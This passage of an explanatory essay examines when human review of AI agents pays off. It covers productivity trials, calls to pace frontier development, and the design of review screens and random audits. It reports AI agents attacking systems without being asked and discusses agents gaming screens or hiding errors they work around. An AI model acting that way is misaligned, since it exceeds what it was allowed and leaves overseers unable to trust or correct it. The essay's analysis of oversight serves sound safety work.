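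A trial at Yale suggests that the loss may grow as models improve. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers professional tasks that took about 26 minutes on average. Each participant worked either alone or with one of 13 language models, assigned at random. Experts graded the results out of 7, and participants earned double pay for a grade of 5 or more. On tasks that needed only analysis and writing, people averaged 3.52 alone and 4.34 with a model. Answers from the models alone improved by about half a point for each tenfold increase in training compute, and the best model averaged more than 6. But people averaged about 4.35 whether they used the best models or weak ones.

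Merali concludes that people made good answers worse, bringing them closer to their own level. The trial is weaker evidence about review, because nobody gave the participants a finished answer to approve. They decided what to ask, so some may never have obtained the answer that would have scored 6, and others may have obtained it and made it worse. Participants did benefit from newer models, with each year of progress cutting the time per task by about 8 percent. They also had a strong reason to submit the better answer if they had it and recognised it, so laziness is unlikely to explain the flat grades.

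### Reasons to keep a person

Keeping a human reviewer can be worthwhile even where the machine makes fewer mistakes, partly because someone can be held accountable. When a decision harms someone, a court or an employer wants to know who made it. Medical regulation and liability still assume a supervising human, according to epocrates. But human supervision only provides real accountability if the supervisor has the time and information to reject a decision. A reviewer who must approve a change every few seconds can be blamed for a bad one but has little chance of preventing it.

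People also have to choose the goals. An agent can use a program to check whether a score went up, but a person has to decide whether that score is worth raising. Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, give the example of a system told to "solve AI", an instruction that leaves out what people need from the solution. Such choices are few compared with the experiments that follow from them, so they usually add little delay.

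The third reason for a human check is that it gives people a chance to stop. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and other developers, including Anthropic, have had similar but less severe incidents. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its training in August and moved resources to safety. After another incident in September, the company stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

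A company that is free to stop can easily accept a delay of eleven days, or 3 percent of a year, but the decision is much harder when competitors carry on.

### Pacing the whole industry

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants developers to slow down together. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that as AI does more of the work of building its successors, its capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control them. The July attack did little damage, but he fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents that behaved just as badly could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

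Amodei saw little sense in earlier calls for a pause because he didn't know what developers would do with the time. The models of 2023 were too weak to show the behaviour that worries him. He thinks today's models are well worth studying, and that spending another year or two on this before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the work he has in mind, including more careful operations, research on what happens inside models, and longer testing.

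Amodei proposes that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic has committed to the first step. In November, he added principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still considers a complete stop neither feasible nor desirable.

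Such an agreement would reduce the competitive disadvantage of waiting for human checks. A developer that waits two months for its evaluators falls two months behind competitors that don't, but loses no ground if they all wait. Each developer therefore needs to be able to see that the others are waiting. The evaluators are meant to confirm this, but access alone may not be enough. METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal safeguards in 2026, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they had not verified the repairs OpenAI told them it had made.

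Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that an unregulated race is dangerous but questions whether the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slower pace could benefit the leading company, whatever its chief executive's motives. This is an argument for giving the decision to someone outside the industry, which Amodei's call for legislation would partly do.

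### The price of waiting

Delay also harms the people who would have benefited. Amodei feels this personally because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is even roughly right, each year of delay would mean many more deaths. But the number of deaths depends on a forecast, as does the size of the risk from moving faster.

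The medical article that epocrates summarises argues against human checks because AI alone may soon treat patients better than doctors who use AI, at tasks such as diagnosis and prescribing. In one comparison of diagnostic reasoning, GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92 percent, while doctors using it had 76 percent. The article makes an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors. Nearly all the evidence comes from written cases and simulations, which leave out the difficulty of getting the facts from a frightened patient. Two of the article's four authors also have a financial interest in autonomous care. But if the results hold in clinics, insisting on a doctor's approval would harm some patients.

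Other opponents of delay worry about losing a lead. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown with the words "whoever wins AI wins", while China's Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. According to Devor, in *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet 'swarm' threat*, OpenAI's Sam Altman was open to slowing down but doubted that competitors would want to coordinate. Amodei shares part of the worry and wants to keep advanced chips from China during any slowdown. Alberto thinks China is too far behind for a slowdown to endanger the American lead, but that argument doesn't apply to a developer whose closest rival is a few weeks behind.

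Elon Musk thinks research is unlikely to slow, but suggested as a compromise that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That would put the human check just before release, so it would delay only the product. It would have done little about the incidents at OpenAI, which involved models still in development.

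### Machines that people can work with

Gabriel Unger, an economist at Stanford, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, would rather redesign AI agents than choose between accepting the delay of a human check and removing the check. They object to the usual arrangement, in which a person gives an agent a task, walks away and checks the result later. That person is formally in the loop but has no part in the work. Unger and Narayanan want agents that show their sources, assumptions and uncertainties and take directions while they work, and that respond quickly enough for a conversation.

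Unger and Narayanan ask readers to imagine a world without open-source software, where developers had trained coding agents to produce finished programs in machine code. No programmer could have read or corrected the result. Programmers can work with today's agents because the agents write source code, which they learned to do from public records of how people develop software. Law and medicine have no comparable public records of work in progress, so Unger and Narayanan think somebody will have to collect such records.

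The proposal fits a broader view Narayanan developed with Sayash Kapoor. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) compares AI with electricity in factories. Owners first replaced steam engines with electric power and gained little. The large gains came after about 40 years, when they had rearranged the whole factory around machines that could be placed anywhere. If AI is similar, a company that replaces one reviewer with a model and changes nothing else should expect a modest improvement.

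Bainbridge had already pointed out that a computer whose decisions an operator must check in detail has to use methods, and work at a speed, that the operator can follow, even if other methods would be more efficient. Unger and Narayanan set out a research agenda and don't estimate how much efficiency this loses. The loss could be small for an agent that writes a short note about each assumption, and very large for ten thousand agents working in parallel.

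Weston and Foerster, researchers at Meta, apply a similar idea, which they call co-improvement, to AI research. Developers would build and test models specifically for their ability to help human researchers find problems, design experiments and analyse errors, instead of trying to remove the researchers as soon as possible. Weston and Foerster argue that this would be safer, because people could steer at each step, and faster, because people and AI are currently good at different things and the field still needs ideas that neither has found.

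Their paper is a position paper with no experiments, and the evidence for the claim about speed is mixed. The researchers who graded the agents in the shadow evaluations plainly had better judgement about which tests to trust, so a partnership should have helped there. But Chen and colleagues' agents did no better when they started from human ideas, and Gusev and Bernal Neira found that their own involvement mostly made the agents stop and wait. Vaccaro and colleagues' results suggest that people help where they are still better than the machine. Weston and Foerster expect AI to overtake people in more and more respects. As it does, speed will become a weaker reason to involve people, but steering the research will remain a reason for as long as people care where it goes.

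### Where to put the check

A check is worth making if it prevents more damage than it costs. For a single change to a program, the expected gain from a review is

V = pqL − (1 − p)fG − C

Here p is the chance that the change has a serious defect, q is the chance that the reviewer catches it, and L is the loss that catching it prevents. The reviewer may also reject a good change, with probability f, and so lose its value G. C is the cost of the reviewer's time and the delay.

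If p is 0.5 percent, q is 50 percent and L is $20,000, a review prevents $50 of damage on average. If C is $60, f is 2 percent and G is $500, the review also costs $60 and wastes about $10 worth of good changes, so the net loss is about $20. But if the defect would permanently destroy data and L is $1 million, the same review prevents $2,500 of damage. Review is also worthwhile at the original L if an automatic screen has picked out changes of which 15 percent are defective, because it then prevents $1,500 of damage. If somebody can undo the defect in minutes and L is only $400, reviewing even those flagged changes prevents just $30 of damage and isn't worthwhile.

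The common designs put the check in different places:

| Design | When the process waits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every step | Always | Reviewers tire and approve out of habit |
| Approve irreversible steps | Before a deletion, payment or release, for example | Many small reversible steps can add up to serious harm |
| Review flagged cases | When a screen raises an alarm | Nobody sees what the screen misses |
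| Audit random samples | Never, if the audit comes afterwards | Finds few rare defects, and finds them late |
| Set goals and limits in advance | When the process reaches a limit | Covers only the problems somebody foresaw |

Having to approve every step can lead people to stop paying attention, so it may be less safe than it seems, and experienced users of Claude Code tend to stop doing it. Requiring approval only for irreversible steps limits the delay to cases where L is large. This requires a reliable way to recognise such steps, and the agent shouldn't be the one to decide if it can describe its own action as harmless.

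Limits set in advance add the least delay, since software can enforce a budget or a list of permitted systems at machine speed. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap. Stopping a training run usually meets both conditions, because developers can save its state and resume later. For failures that develop within seconds, she thought a reliable automatic response was necessary, and that engineers who couldn't provide one shouldn't build the process if the consequences of failure were unacceptable. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. A controller that keeps compensating for a growing fault can hide it until nobody can correct it, and an agent that works around errors without reporting them may do the same.

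### Two hundred reviews for 10,000 changes

Most companies will combine several of these designs. A company might make 10,000 changes a day, of which 50 have serious defects, and have enough staff to review 200. If the staff choose those 200 at random, they will review an average of one defective change a day, and none on more than a third of days. They will also read about 199 sound changes for every defective one, and Bainbridge expected people's attention to fail at this kind of work.

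Now suppose a program ranks the changes by how suspicious they look, and 60 percent of the defects are among the top 200. For the same amount of work, the reviewers then see 30 defective changes, about one in seven of those they read. If they recognise half of these, they stop 15 a day instead of one every two days. The other 20 defective changes are among the 9,800 that nobody reads.

A real company would not know the 60 percent figure. Its reviewers would find the same number of defects among the flagged changes whether the screen had missed two others or 200. Some missed defects will cause visible trouble later, though it can take months, and others may stay hidden. To estimate how many the screen missed, somebody has to review a random sample of the unflagged changes. If reviewers instead pick the changes that look odd to them, they are only adding a second screen with its own blind spots.

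Suppose that staff do 20 such audits a day and recognise every defect they see. After 50 working days they will have read 1,000 unflagged changes and should have found about two defects. That rate suggests that the screen misses about 20 defects a day, but with so few cases the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 71, so the screen could be catching anywhere from 30 to 93 percent of defects. After 250 days and ten defects, the interval would narrow to between 9 and 36 missed defects a day, or a catch rate between 45 and 76 percent. If the company had to give up 20 of its 200 daily reviews of flagged changes to make time for the audits, its reviewers would see about three fewer defective changes a day. The loss would be smaller if they skipped the least suspicious flagged changes.

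The audits have to continue after the first estimate. If developers train agents to pass the screen, or agents can retry until they pass, a growing share of the remaining defects will be of kinds the screen misses. The screen then flags fewer defects, which looks like an improvement. Random audits can reveal that it isn't one, because no one can predict which changes the auditors will choose, so agents can't prepare those changes specially.

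Auditors count only the defects they recognise. If they catch half, the true number of missed defects is about twice the estimate. The company can measure the share they catch by planting known defects among the audited changes, as OpenAI's contractors did with bugs for CriticGPT, and removing them before they reach users. It can also give auditors more time than ordinary reviewers, since audits happen after the change and don't delay it. At two hours each, 20 audits would take five people a full day.
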